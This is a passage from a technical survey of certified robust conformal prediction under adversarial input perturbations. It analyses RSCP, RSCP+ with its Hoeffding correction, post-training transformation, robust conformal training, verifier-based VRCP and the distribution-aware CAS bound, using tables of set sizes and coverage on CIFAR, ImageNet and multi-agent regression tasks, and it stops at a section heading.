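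The larger drawback is lower accuracy, since the network must classify noisy images. With a network trained only on clean CIFAR10 images and σ = 0.5, the sets contained nine of the ten labels on average. Gendler and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, which made the sets much smaller but the networks less accurate. On CIFAR10, accuracy without an attack was 89.94% for the ordinary network, 75.19% for one trained and tested with σ = 0.25, and 47.99% at σ = 1. On ImageNet, it fell from 75.69% to 61.04% at σ = 0.5.

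A larger σ reduces the shift ε/σ but makes the classifier worse, so doubling the radius enlarges the prediction sets even if one doubles the noise to match. Yan and colleagues kept ε/σ at 0.5 on CIFAR10 and measured average RSCP set sizes of 2.11, 3.30 and 5.76 at radii of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The threshold shift was the same each time, so the growth must come from the noise.

### The missing correction

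The bound applies to the exact average s̄, but the defender only has ŝ, the average over N noisy copies of the input (Monte Carlo samples). For a score between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of ŝ across runs on the same image can be as large as 0.5/√N, or about 0.03 with 256 samples. The true label's ŝ can therefore exceed the raised threshold even if its s̄ does not.

Sampling doesn't break the coverage guarantee on clean data, because each ŝ is a randomized score, like APS, and the calibration and test scores remain exchangeable. The proof has a gap at the step from the clean input to the attacked one, because the ε/σ bound relates only the exact averages at those two points. Gendler and colleagues knew that the proof didn't account for sampling error and left bounding it to future work. RSCP still covered more than 90% of attacked images in both groups' tests, probably because the outputs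 of real networks change less than the worst-case step function does.

The threshold depends on every calibration score, so correcting for sampling error by bounding it in each score requires all the bounds to hold at once. Yan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calibration images, each with a 99.9% confidence bound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the bounds hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

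### RSCP+ step by step

Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the sampled average itself as the nonconformity score. Their method, RSCP+, only has to control sampling error for the test image. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by more than

b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

with probability at most β. The same holds for falling short of it by more than b. The method goes like this:

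1. For each calibration example, average the score of the true label over N noisy copies.
2. Let q be the value of rank ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + 2β)⌉ among these averages. This is the usual threshold, but at a slightly higher coverage level.
3. For the received input x̃, compute the sampled average ŝ(x̃, y) for every label y.
4. Include y if ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ). If q + b is 1 or more, include every label.

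For the proof, let x be the clean test input and y its true label. Three things can go wrong:

- The clean sampled average ŝ(x, y) may exceed q. This has probability at most α − 2β.
- The clean exact average s̄(x, y) may exceed ŝ(x, y) + b. This has probability at most β.
- The attacked sampled average ŝ(x̃, y) may exceed s̄(x̃, y) + b. This also has probability at most β.

If none of them happens, the ε/σ bound connects the two exact averages and the true label enters the set. Their three probabilities add up to α, so robust coverage is at least 1 − α. The defender never computes ŝ(x, y), because x is hidden, but the proof only requires that it exist. The last step also requires the defender to draw the noise after the attacker chooses x̃. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for an input on which those samples give a misleading average.

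### What the correction costs

Suppose q = 0.6, ε/σ = 0.5 and β = 0.001. With a perfect average, the threshold would rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) + 0.5), or about 0.77. With 256 samples, b is 0.116. Adding it to q gives 0.716, the shift raises this to 0.858, and moving the other b to the right-hand side gives 0.97. The score can't exceed 1, so almost every label enters the set. For the HPS score, a label needs an average probability of only 0.03, whereas it would need 0.23 with a perfect average.

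| Samples per image | b | Threshold 0.6 rises to | All sets are trivial if q is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect average | 0 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.232 | above 1 | 0.36 |

Yan and colleagues used ε/σ = 0.5, β = 0.001 and 256 samples in their main experiments. With the ordinary HPS and APS scores, RSCP+ returned all 10 labels on CIFAR10, all 100 on CIFAR100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. The calibrated thresholds were therefore almost certainly above 0.64.

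The extra 2β in the coverage level has little to do with this, since with 4,750 calibration images it moves the threshold only from rank 4,276 to rank 4,286. A larger β doesn't help much either, since β = 0.01 still leaves b at 0.095. More samples reduce b, but halving it takes four times as many, and reaching 0.01 would take about 35,000 network runs per image.

The empirical Bernstein inequality can give a smaller margin from the same samples. It uses the measured variance of the noisy scores, and its margin is smaller than b when the scores vary little, as they typically do for clearly wrong labels, whose scores stay close to 1. With 256 samples, the margin for a label whose score doesn't vary at all is 0.070 instead of 0.116, so such labels stay out of the prediction set as long as q is below about 0.72. Yan and colleagues could use this inequality only for the received input, because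 the defender can't sample noise around the clean input, which is hidden from the defender.

### Transforming the score

The first remedy that Yan and colleagues proposed is a post-training transformation (PTT), which changes the base score before the averaging. It needs a separate held-out set of labelled images, 500 in their experiments, and has two steps:

1. Replace the score by its rank r among the held-out scores, divided by the number of held-out images, so that r runs from 0 to 1.
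2. Apply a steep sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−(r − 0.9)/T)), with T = 1/400.

The sigmoid rises from 0.02 at r = 0.89 to 0.98 at r = 0.91, so it is nearly a step function. After averaging, the score is roughly the share of noisy copies on which the label fits worse than 90% of the held-out examples.

The new score still lies between 0 and 1, so the ε/σ bound applies to it. Transforming the score after averaging could invalidate the bound. The coverage guarantee still holds because the held-out images are separate from the calibration set and the same transformation applies to calibration and test scores.

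PTT makes the sets smaller because it leaves fewer scores close to the threshold, so raising the threshold lets in fewer labels. Yan and colleagues estimate the unnecessary coverage as ε/σ times the slope of the smoothed scores' distribution function at the threshold. They can't set that slope directly, so they reduce the slope for the base score instead. After step 1 it is 1, because ranks are evenly spread, and after step 2 it is 4T, or 0.01. (An appendix recommends a large T, but this formula calls for a small one, as does the main text.)

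A toy problem in the same paper shows how much this can matter. The input x is a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and the correct label is "left" for negative x and "right" for positive x. The model gives "right" a probability of x + 0.5, which is also the HPS score of "left". At 90% coverage the threshold is 0.45, the score at x = −0.05. With ε = σ = 0.01, an attacker can raise this score only to 0.46, but because ε/σ is 1, the bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.45) + 1), or 0.81. The prediction sets then contain 1.62 labels on average, compared with 0.92 under exact bounds.

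If the score of "left" instead jumps from 0 to 1 at x = −0.05, its average over the noise is Φ((x + 0.05)/σ), so the threshold is 0.5 and the bound raises it to 0.84. The smoothed score reaches 0.84 at x = −0.04, which is the farthest the attacker can move a point from −0.05. The average set size falls to 0.92. Here ε/σ is exact because the score is the same step function that was the worst case in the derivation.

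PTT also helped with image classifiers, though they aren't this simple. With uncorrected RSCP on CIFAR10, raising the threshold added 0.63 labels to the average HPS set without PTT and 0.31 with it. However, Yan and colleagues constructed a score for which PTT increased the average set size from 0.525 to 0.529 at a 50% coverage target, though they saw no such case in their image experiments.

### Training for small robust sets

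The second remedy, robust conformal training (RCT), adapts conformal training, which Stutz and colleagues designed to simulate conformal prediction while the network trains. Conformal training splits each batch of training images in two, using one part to compute a threshold and the other to form prediction sets. Ranking scores and comparing them with a threshold give no useful gradients, so the method uses smooth approximations of both, and each label belongs to the set to a degree between 0 and 1. The loss penalizes a low degree for the true label and a large sum of the degrees over all labels.

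RCT adds the steps of RSCP to this simulation. It averages each score over eight noisy copies, applies Φ⁻¹ and raises the threshold by ε/σ. Yan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network, which took about 95 minutes on two V100 graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes for conformal training. The approximations in training don't affect the coverage guarantee, because calibration happens afterwards.

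The simulation needs to include the noise. On CIFAR10 with uncorrected RSCP and the HPS score, conformal training increased the average set size from 2.11 to 3.50, while RCT reduced it to 1.93.

### Set sizes with the guarantee

The table gives average set sizes at a 90% coverage target. The radius is 0.125 with σ = 0.25 on both CIFAR datasets, and 0.25 with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. The RSCP+ results use 256 samples per image. The RSCP results have no sampling correction and come from attacked images.

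| Dataset and score | RSCP | RSCP+ | RSCP+ with PTT | RSCP+ with PTT and RCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, HPS | 2.11 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR10, APS | 2.75 | 10 | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR100, HPS | 14.30 | 100 | 26.06 | 18.30 |
| CIFAR100, APS | 16.19 | 100 | 21.96 | 20.01 |
| ImageNet, HPS | 16.64 | 1,000 | 1,000 (59.12 with Bernstein) | not tested |
| ImageNet, APS | 51.72 | 1,000 | 94.66 (70.87 with Bernstein) | not tested |

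Yan and colleagues report that the remedies make prediction sets up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet, 5.46 times on CIFAR100 and 4.36 times on CIFAR10. The baseline sets contain every class, so each factor is the number of classes divided by the new set size.

RCT did little on CIFAR10. With HPS, the set sizes with and without RCT agree to three decimals under both the Hoeffding and Bernstein margins. With APS, RCT made the sets slightly larger. It helped on CIFAR100 with both scores.

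A few complete failures inflate some of these averages. For ImageNet with HPS and the Bernstein margin, the average is 59.12, but the standard deviation over 50 random splits is 135.87. These numbers are consistent with one split in which every set contained all 1,000 labels and 49 splits that averaged about 40. The CIFAR100 average of 26.06 is consistent with two such failures and an average of about 23 in the other splits, so RCT's improvement there comes partly from avoiding them. A user calibrates only once and could get a split that fails this way.

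More samples make these failures less likely and the sets smaller. The next table uses PTT with the HPS score at the same radii.

| Samples per image | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | – | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR100 | 39.95 | 26.06 | 13.60 | 12.43 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.12 | 19.68 | 10.34 | – | – |

With 1,024 samples per image, the ImageNet sets are smaller than those of uncorrected RSCP without PTT, and their guarantee is valid. But calibrating on 24,750 images takes about 25 million network runs, and each prediction takes another 1,024. Jeary and colleagues, who used RSCP+ as a baseline for their verifiers, note that it often gives trivial sets.

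### High-dimensional inputs

The formula ε/σ doesn't contain the number of inputs d. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so one can choose coordinates in which x is the origin and x̃ differs from it in only one coordinate. The other coordinates then don't affect the bound. Yet Massena and colleagues, whose own method competes with smoothing, write that the radii smoothing can certify are much worse in high dimensions, citing theoretical work by Wu and colleagues (2024).

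Whether this is a problem depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r has corners at an ℓ2 distance of r√d from its center, so the shift needed to cover the whole ball is r√d/σ. No bound that uses only the average score under Gaussian noise can use a smaller shift, because a step function that rises toward a corner and has an average of p at the center has an average of exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r√d/σ) at that corner.

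Suppose the attacker may change every value by one brightness step, or 1/255. The corners of the allowed region are then 0.22 away from the original for a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, and 1.52 away for an ImageNet image with 150,528. Keeping the shift at 0.5 requires σ = 0.43 on CIFAR and σ = 3.0 on ImageNet, even though pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The accuracy of Gendler and colleagues' ImageNet network had fallen to 47.73% at σ = 1.

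Under the ℓ2 norm, the shift stays the same as d grows, but a fixed radius allows less change per pixel value. A radius of 0.25 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each value by 0.0006, about a sixth of a brightness step. The CIFAR radius is half as large but allows a change of 0.0023 per value. To keep the change per value constant, ε has to grow in proportion to √d, and σ has to grow at the same rate to keep the shift the same.

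Redundancy between pixels can offset this. For example, enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles the ℓ2 size of any given visible change, but averaging each block halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the network can tolerate twice the σ. Real high-resolution images probably gain less, because they contain fine detail that this averaging would blur.

Each noisy copy of a larger input also takes more memory, so Gendler and colleagues used only 64 copies on ImageNet. With the Hoeffding correction at β = 0.001, using 64 samples makes every prediction set trivial once the threshold reaches 0.36.

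## Bounding scores with neural network verifiers, 2024

Jeary and colleagues used a verifier to bound the original network's scores, instead of averaging scores over noise. Their framework, verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), has two versions. VRCP-I (for inference) computes the bounds at test time, and VRCP-C (for calibration) computes them at calibration time. Neither version requires a correction for sampling error, and both work for any norm that the verifier supports, but the verifier requires the network's weights.

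### From output bounds to score bounds

For a classifier, the verifier returns a lowest probability p_min(x, y) and a highest probability p_max(x, y) for each label over the ball around x. With the score 1 − f(x)_y, the bounds on the score are

L(x, y) = 1 − p_max(x, y) for VRCP-I,

Uᵢ = 1 − p_min(xᵢ, yᵢ) for VRCP-C.

Suppose q = 0.85 and the verifier bounds the probability of "dog" between 0.04 and 0.20 over the ball. Then L is 0.80, which is below q, so VRCP-I includes "dog".

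For regression with the CQR score, the verifier bounds the two predicted quantiles, t_lo and t_hi. VRCP-I returns the interval from the lower bound on t_lo minus q to the upper bound on t_hi plus q. VRCP-C computes its calibration scores from the upper bound on t_lo and the lower bound on t_hi.

Jeary and colleagues prove that the VRCP-I interval contains exactly those y for which

max{lowest t_lo − y, y − highest t_hi} ≤ q.

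The left side can be well below the true minimum score, because the two extremes may occur at different inputs. Suppose that within the ball the quantiles move together from 0 and 1 up to 10 and 11. For y = 5, the minimum score is −0.5, but the formula gives −5. This gap doesn't make the VRCP-I interval too wide if the quantile bounds are exact and no ordinary interval in the ball is empty. The ordinary interval moves continuously with the input and covers everything between its lowest and highest positions, so the VRCP-I interval is exactly the union of the ordinary intervals.

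### The verifiers and their running times

Jeary and colleagues computed their bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library for linear relaxation. They used α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lower bounding lines, on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and plain CROWN on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes.

Their paper mistakenly describes α-CROWN as a branch-and-bound algorithm. Xu and colleagues tune the slopes by gradient steps, and branch and bound is a separate search that calls this procedure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also uses the name α-CROWN for the gradient-based tuning, and the library documentation, auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, lists it as "optimized-CROWN". The image results therefore almost certainly come from tuned slopes without splitting neurons. Splitting could have tightened the bounds further, so a verifier could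 probably give smaller sets on these networks than those reported below.

| Dataset | Convolutional + linear layers | Test accuracy | Verifier | Bounding time per image | Smoothing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2 + 2 | 76.5% | α-CROWN | 0.5 s | 0.09 s |
| CIFAR100 | 3 + 2 | 55.7% | α-CROWN | 7.2 s | 0.09 s |
| TinyImageNet | 4 + 2 | 29.7% | CROWN | 0.2 s | 0.24 s |

These times are for an NVIDIA A40 graphics card. The CIFAR100 network has one more convolutional layer than the CIFAR10 network and ten times as many outputs. These differences probably explain most of why bounding takes fourteen times as long for CIFAR100, since CROWN works backwards from every output and every undecided neuron.

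Jeary and colleagues chose CROWN for the largest network because α-CROWN is slower. If one run of CROWN takes 0.2 seconds, 200 tuning steps of α-CROWN would take at least 40 seconds per image, or 4.6 days for 10,000 images. Fewer steps would take less time, but memory may also have been a problem, because computing gradients usually means storing intermediate results.

An image's bounds are the same whether it is used for calibration or testing, so they can be computed once and reused in every random split of the data. For CIFAR100, bounding 10,000 images at 7.2 seconds each takes 20 hours.

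### Results on images

Jeary and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary images, without noise or attacks, because they assumed that ε is unknown during training. They randomly split the remaining images 50 times, each time using 4,500 for calibration, 5,000 for testing and 500 for the transformation that PTT requires. The target coverage was 90%. They attacked the test images with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), at an ℓ2 radius of 0.03 on CIFAR10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. For comparison, they ran RSCP+ on the same networks with 1,024 noisy copies per image and σ = 2ε. The table gives coverage under attack and average set size, with 95% confidence intervals for the sizes that varied most between splits.

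| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.72 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.36 ± 0.78 | 92.5%, 26.4 ± 9.7 | 93.1%, 90.6 ± 20.1 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.45 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.02 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

VRCP-I has the smallest average set size of the robust methods on all three datasets. But on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, its average lies inside the confidence interval for RSCP+ with PTT, so the difference could be due to chance.

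Jeary and colleagues report that PTT gave reasonable sets in some splits and trivial ones in others, so its averages mix two very different outcomes. If every split either failed completely or gave sets of one typical size, we can calculate the number of failures and the typical size from the published averages and confidence intervals. The coverage figures fit the same pattern.

| Dataset | Splits where PTT failed (estimate) | PTT set size in the other splits (estimate) | VRCP-I set size |
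|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 37 of 50 | 3.7 | 4.45 |
| CIFAR100 | 9 of 50 | 10 | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 of 50 | 44 | 72.5 |

When PTT worked, its sets were probably smaller than VRCP's, and less than half the size on CIFAR100. VRCP's clear advantage in this experiment is reliability, since its set sizes barely changed between splits. A user whose PTT calibration fails can't draw new splits until one works, because choosing the most favourable of several thresholds would weaken the coverage guarantee.

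The choice of noise level may also have put smoothing at a disadvantage. With σ = 2ε, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.04 to 0.06, and the networks had not been trained on noisy images. At such small radii, a defender could make the threshold shift ε/σ much smaller by using more noise and a network trained for it. Yan and colleagues had done this with σ = 0.25, and their RSCP+ sets with PTT averaged 2.29 labels on CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.125. Those sets are also valid at a radius of 0.03 and are about half the size of VRCP-I's. Accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference, since a CIFAR10 network that Gendler and colleagues trained at this noise level classified 75.2% of images correctly, about the same as the network here.

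Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report a similar result for their own method, which also uses random noise. At the same very small radius, its sets were half the size of VRCP's. They suggest that randomization inherently helps robust conformal prediction, because smoothed predictions lose coverage more slowly under attack even without a certified bound. Neither comparison uses the same network for both methods, so both are weaker evidence than a controlled test.

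Jeary and colleagues also varied ε from 0.01 to 0.05 and found that VRCP's sets were consistently smaller on average than those of the two RSCP+ variants. The caption in the published version labels these results as CIFAR100, but the plotted set sizes stop at 10 and the text refers to the CIFAR10 model, so the results almost certainly come from CIFAR10. If so, PTT's frequent failures on that dataset probably inflate its average set sizes here too.

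### Weak attacks and loose bounds

The attacks did little damage, since ordinary conformal prediction still covered 87.8% to 89.0% of the attacked images. An ℓ2 budget of 0.03 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by about a seventh of a brightness step. When Gendler and colleagues attacked CIFAR10 images at a radius about four times as large, coverage fell to 27%, although they used a different network. The image experiments therefore test VRCP only against attacks that ordinary conformal prediction nearly withstands.

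VRCP covered 95.8% to 99.5% of the attacked images, well above its 90% target. The results for VRCP-C are the clearest evidence of why. By construction, about 10% of its upper bounds lie above the threshold Q, for test images as well as calibration images, so its coverage would be almost exactly 90% with exact bounds and the strongest possible attack. But on CIFAR10, PGD raised only 0.5% of the test scores above Q. For about 19 in 20 of the images whose upper bound exceeded Q, the attack found no point where the score did. That share was about five in six on CIFAR100 and two in three on TinyImageNet.

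Either PGD missed much worse points in the ball, or the verifier's upper bounds were too high. Loose bounds are probably the main reason, because 100 steps of PGD on a small undefended network should come close to the maximum at such a small radius. The excess coverage of VRCP-I is harder to interpret, because bounding at test time can raise coverage above 90% even when the bounds are exact.

VRCP-I's sets were much larger than the attack alone would require. They were 2.6 times as large as the ordinary ones on CIFAR10, 3.4 times on CIFAR100 and 1.9 times on TinyImageNet, while the measured loss of coverage under attack was only one or two percentage points. Raising the target coverage of ordinary conformal prediction by a few points would probably have maintained coverage under this attack with smaller sets, but without any guarantee against a stronger attack.

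### The ℓ∞ test

On the same CIFAR10 network, Jeary and colleagues also tested an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to about a quarter of a brightness step.

| Method | Coverage under attack | Set size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.2% | 1.74 |
| VRCP-I | 94.7% | 2.26 |
| VRCP-C | 93.1% | 2.34 |

This attack lowered ordinary coverage slightly more than the ℓ2 attack had, yet VRCP-I needed only about half as many labels as before, so the bounds must have been much tighter.

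This is probably because a convolutional neuron sees only a small patch of the image. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on one patch, so the input of a first-layer neuron with weights w can change by up to 0.03‖w‖₂. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it can change by up to 0.001‖w‖₁. For a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, this is at most 0.0052‖w‖₂, about a sixth as much. An ℓ2 attacker can't apply the full perturbation to every patch at once, but the verifier doesn't account for this limit because it computes each neuron's interval separately. As a result, it leaves many more neurons undecided.

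Smoothing can also cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.001 used in this test, because on a CIFAR image that ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.055. Yan and colleagues used smoothing to obtain sets averaging 2.29 labels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.125. Those sets are also valid for the ℓ∞ ball, and they are about as small as VRCP-I's. Jeary and colleagues present support for norms other than ℓ2 as an advantage over smoothing, but they ran no smoothing method in this test.

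### Results on regression

For regression, Jeary and colleagues used three simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane with fixed landmarks:

- In Adversary, two agents try to reach a goal landmark while avoiding an opponent.
- In Spread, three agents try to stay close to three landmarks.
- In Push, an opponent tries to keep one agent away from a landmark.

A three-layer network predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles of the total reward over the next five steps from the initial state of the simulation. Jeary and colleagues used 1,000 examples for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They computed the bounds with CROWN and attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input by ε in a single step. The table gives coverage under attack and average interval length for three ℓ∞ radii.

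| Task | ε | Ordinary | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.01 | 87.1%, 0.480 | 92.8%, 0.605 | 91.0%, 0.534 |
| Adversary | 0.02 | 83.4%, 0.484 | 95.1%, 0.673 | 92.3%, 0.606 |
| Adversary | 0.04 | 74.5%, 0.490 | 98.5%, 0.855 | 96.6%, 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 86.4%, 0.595 | 92.9%, 0.690 | 90.8%, 0.663 |
| Spread | 0.02 | 83.4%, 0.602 | 95.8%, 0.769 | 93.5%, 0.762 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 76.8%, 0.612 | 99.1%, 0.992 | 97.7%, 1.054 |
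| Push | 0.01 | 89.1%, 0.643 | 91.7%, 0.687 | 90.5%, 0.674 |
| Push | 0.02 | 87.5%, 0.646 | 93.4%, 0.721 | 91.0%, 0.711 |
| Push | 0.04 | 84.1%, 0.652 | 96.1%, 0.800 | 92.4%, 0.795 |

These results make a stronger case for VRCP than the image results do. The attack lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to as low as 74.5%, and both versions of VRCP restored it to more than 90% in every case. At ε = 0.01, VRCP-C covered between 90.5% and 91.0%, which is close to what exact bounds would give under the strongest attack, so the bounds on this small network must have been fairly tight. They loosened as the radius grew, and at ε = 0.04 the robust intervals were between 22% and 74% longer than the ordinary ones.

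### Why the better version depends on the task

VRCP-I gave smaller sets than VRCP-C in all four image tests. In eight of the nine regression tests, it had higher coverage than VRCP-C, but its intervals were longer, by up to 13%. Jeary and colleagues say that VRCP-I is more conservative in regression "without sacrificing efficiency", but this holds only for Spread at ε = 0.04, where its intervals were shorter and also covered more.

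This is probably because a loose bound affects a set of labels differently from how it affects an interval. In classification, a loose test bound enlarges the set only if it moves a label across the threshold, and even if every bound is useless, the set can't grow beyond the full list of labels. VRCP-C, by contrast, raises the threshold for every image.

In regression, any looseness in VRCP-I's quantile bounds adds directly to the length of the interval, without limit, so a few inputs with very loose bounds can noticeably raise the average length. In VRCP-C, those inputs only put a few more calibration scores above the threshold, and how far above doesn't matter. But if loose bounds become common, the threshold rises for every input. That may have happened in Spread, where VRCP-C had shorter intervals than VRCP-I at the two smaller radii and longer ones at 0.04.

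This can't be the whole explanation. At ε = 0, both versions reduce to ordinary conformal prediction, so the difference in length should start small and grow with the radius. Instead, VRCP-I's excess length was greatest at the smallest radius in all three tasks. In Adversary, it was 0.071 at ε = 0.01 and 0.049 at ε = 0.04. Something else may have lengthened VRCP-I's intervals, perhaps a difference in how the code computed the two kinds of interval. Jeary and colleagues don't discuss this.

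### Limits and later work

Jeary and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized networks, and state that incomplete verifiers would give bounds "too loose to be useful" on large ones. They expect better verifiers to improve VRCP directly. Adversarial training would also help, because it makes networks easier to verify. Their results therefore don't show how small the prediction sets could be on a network trained for verification.

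Later papers on robust conformal prediction have mostly bounded the scores in other ways. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still described verification as typically limited to smaller models of known architectures, and noted that verifiers often need adapting for new types of layer. Like the method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, theirs uses random noise so that it works without access to the weights.

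Verifier bounds can also certify how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction keeps under attack, without changing its prediction sets. Massena and colleagues do this with m labelled examples not used for training or calibration. The share of these examples with s_max(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ q estimates the worst-case coverage of the ordinary sets. Subtracting a margin for sampling error gives a lower bound that holds for all radii at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound applies to the particular threshold the user has calibrated, not to an average over calibration sets.

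The examples have to be new because q is a quantile of the calibration scores, so those scores can't test it independently. Gendler and colleagues overlooked this in their lower bound on coverage, and Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the mistake in 2024. The estimate from calibration maxima in the worked example above is therefore not a guarantee.

Massena and colleagues designed the audit for their own networks, but it remains valid if a verifier's upper bound replaces s_max, since a bound that is too high can only lower the certified coverage. With VRCP's bounds, the user would keep the small ordinary sets, such as the 1.72 labels on CIFAR10, but the loose bounds that made VRCP's sets large would instead make the certified coverage low.

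## Tighter bounds on noise-averaged scores, 2024 to 2025

RSCP bounds a smoothed score using only its average over the noise, so it has to allow for the worst function with that average. Two later methods give tighter bounds. CAS (CDF-aware sets), which Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores. BinCP (binarized conformal prediction), by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, counts how many of the noisy scores fall below a cutoff. On CIFAR10, BinCP gives small sets with about 150 noisy copies of each image, whereas CAS's sets grow sharply with fewer than 2,000.

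### What the average leaves out

The bound behind CAS comes from *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The paper gives an extreme example in which every noisy copy of an image scores exactly 0.55. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere, and no perturbation can change its average. But a function that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other can also average 0.55, and an attacker can raise that average to 0.73 when ε/σ = 0.5. A bound that uses only the average must therefore be 0.73 for both functions.

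RSCP and CAS both compute the highest average around x̃ among all functions with values between 0 and 1 that agree with what the defender knows about the scores around x. If the defender knew nothing, this maximum would be 1. Each additional fact can lower the maximum but never raise it, because it can only narrow the set of possible functions. RSCP uses only the average of the noisy scores, while CAS uses the share of them above each of several levels.

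### Bounding one level at a time

Let G(t) be the share of noisy copies of x whose scores exceed t. The average score is the area under G between 0 and 1. Each copy's score either exceeds t or doesn't, so the argument behind RSCP applies to G(t), which an attacker can raise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(t)) + ε/σ). Kumar and colleagues apply this bound at each t and integrate over t to bound the average score.

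In practice one uses finitely many levels 0 = b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m = 1, which divide the scores into bins. Counting every score as if it lay at the top of its bin gives

upper bound = b₂ + Σ (bⱼ₊₁ − bⱼ) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(bⱼ)) + ε/σ), with the sum over j from 2 to m − 1.

The lower bound rounds every score down to the bottom of its bin and subtracts ε/σ instead of adding it. For both bounds, the worst-case function is a step function that rises or falls in the direction of the attack, with one step per level.

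Suppose two labels both have an average score of 0.5, and ε/σ = 0.5.

| Label | Noisy scores | Bounds from the average | Bounds from the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half are 0.4, half are 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| B | half are 0, half are 1 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.69 |

All of A's scores are at least 0.4, so only the part between 0.4 and 0.6 can change. Half the scores exceed any given level in that range, and the attacker can raise this share to 0.69, so the upper bound is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.54. With a threshold of 0.4, test-time bounding from the average would include both labels, while bounding from the distribution excludes A. Using the distribution doesn't tighten the bounds for B, because B's scores are already as spread out as they can be.

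With fine enough bins, the bound from the distribution is never worse than the bound from the average, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ) is concave in p, so averaging it over the levels can't give more than applying it to the average. With coarse bins, the bound from the distribution can be worse. For example, if the only level between 0 and 1 were 0.5, the upper bound for A would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.85. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that one could also constrain the average, but they use only the distribution.

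### Correcting for sampling at calibration time

The defender has to estimate G from N noisy copies. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − β, the estimated share is within √(ln(2/β)/(2N)) of the true one at all levels at once. RSCP+ corrects for sampling at the test image, but Zargarbashi and colleagues build their correction on calibration-time bounding. With n calibration examples, K labels and a total failure probability η, it goes like this:

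1. For each calibration example, estimate G for the true label and raise it by the DKW margin for β = η/(2n).
2. Compute the upper bound over the ball from the raised shares.
3. Take the threshold Q from these upper bounds at coverage level 1 − α + η instead of 1 − α.
4. For the received input, average the noisy scores of each label and subtract an empirical Bernstein margin that fails with probability at most η/(2K). Include the label if the result is at most Q.

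All n calibration bounds have to hold at the same time, a difficulty that Yan and colleagues avoided. CAS handles it by giving each bound a tiny share of η. This widens the margin only slightly, because the margin depends on that share through the square root of a logarithm. With η = 0.002, going from 150 calibration examples to 10,000 makes the DKW margin only 15% wider.

The number of noisy copies matters much more, because the shift magnifies small errors near 0. Suppose all noisy copies of a calibration image score 0, the best possible result. With 150 calibration images and ε/σ = 0.5, the upper bound for this image is still about 0.07 with 10,000 copies, 0.14 with 2,000 and 0.37 with 150.

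Zargarbashi and colleagues found that CAS gave clearly smaller sets when they made the correction at calibration time rather than at test time, while RSCP did about equally well either way. They explain this by the shape of the score distributions. Most wrong labels have noisy scores close to 1, and the DKW margin is needlessly wide for such concentrated scores. If the margin is 0.05, a label whose noisy copies all score 1 must be treated as if 5% of them scored 0, and the shift raises this to 13%. The Bernstein margin is small when scores barely vary, so it suits wrong labels better. True labels tend to have more spread-out scores, so the DKW margin does less harm there.

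### How much CAS improved on RSCP

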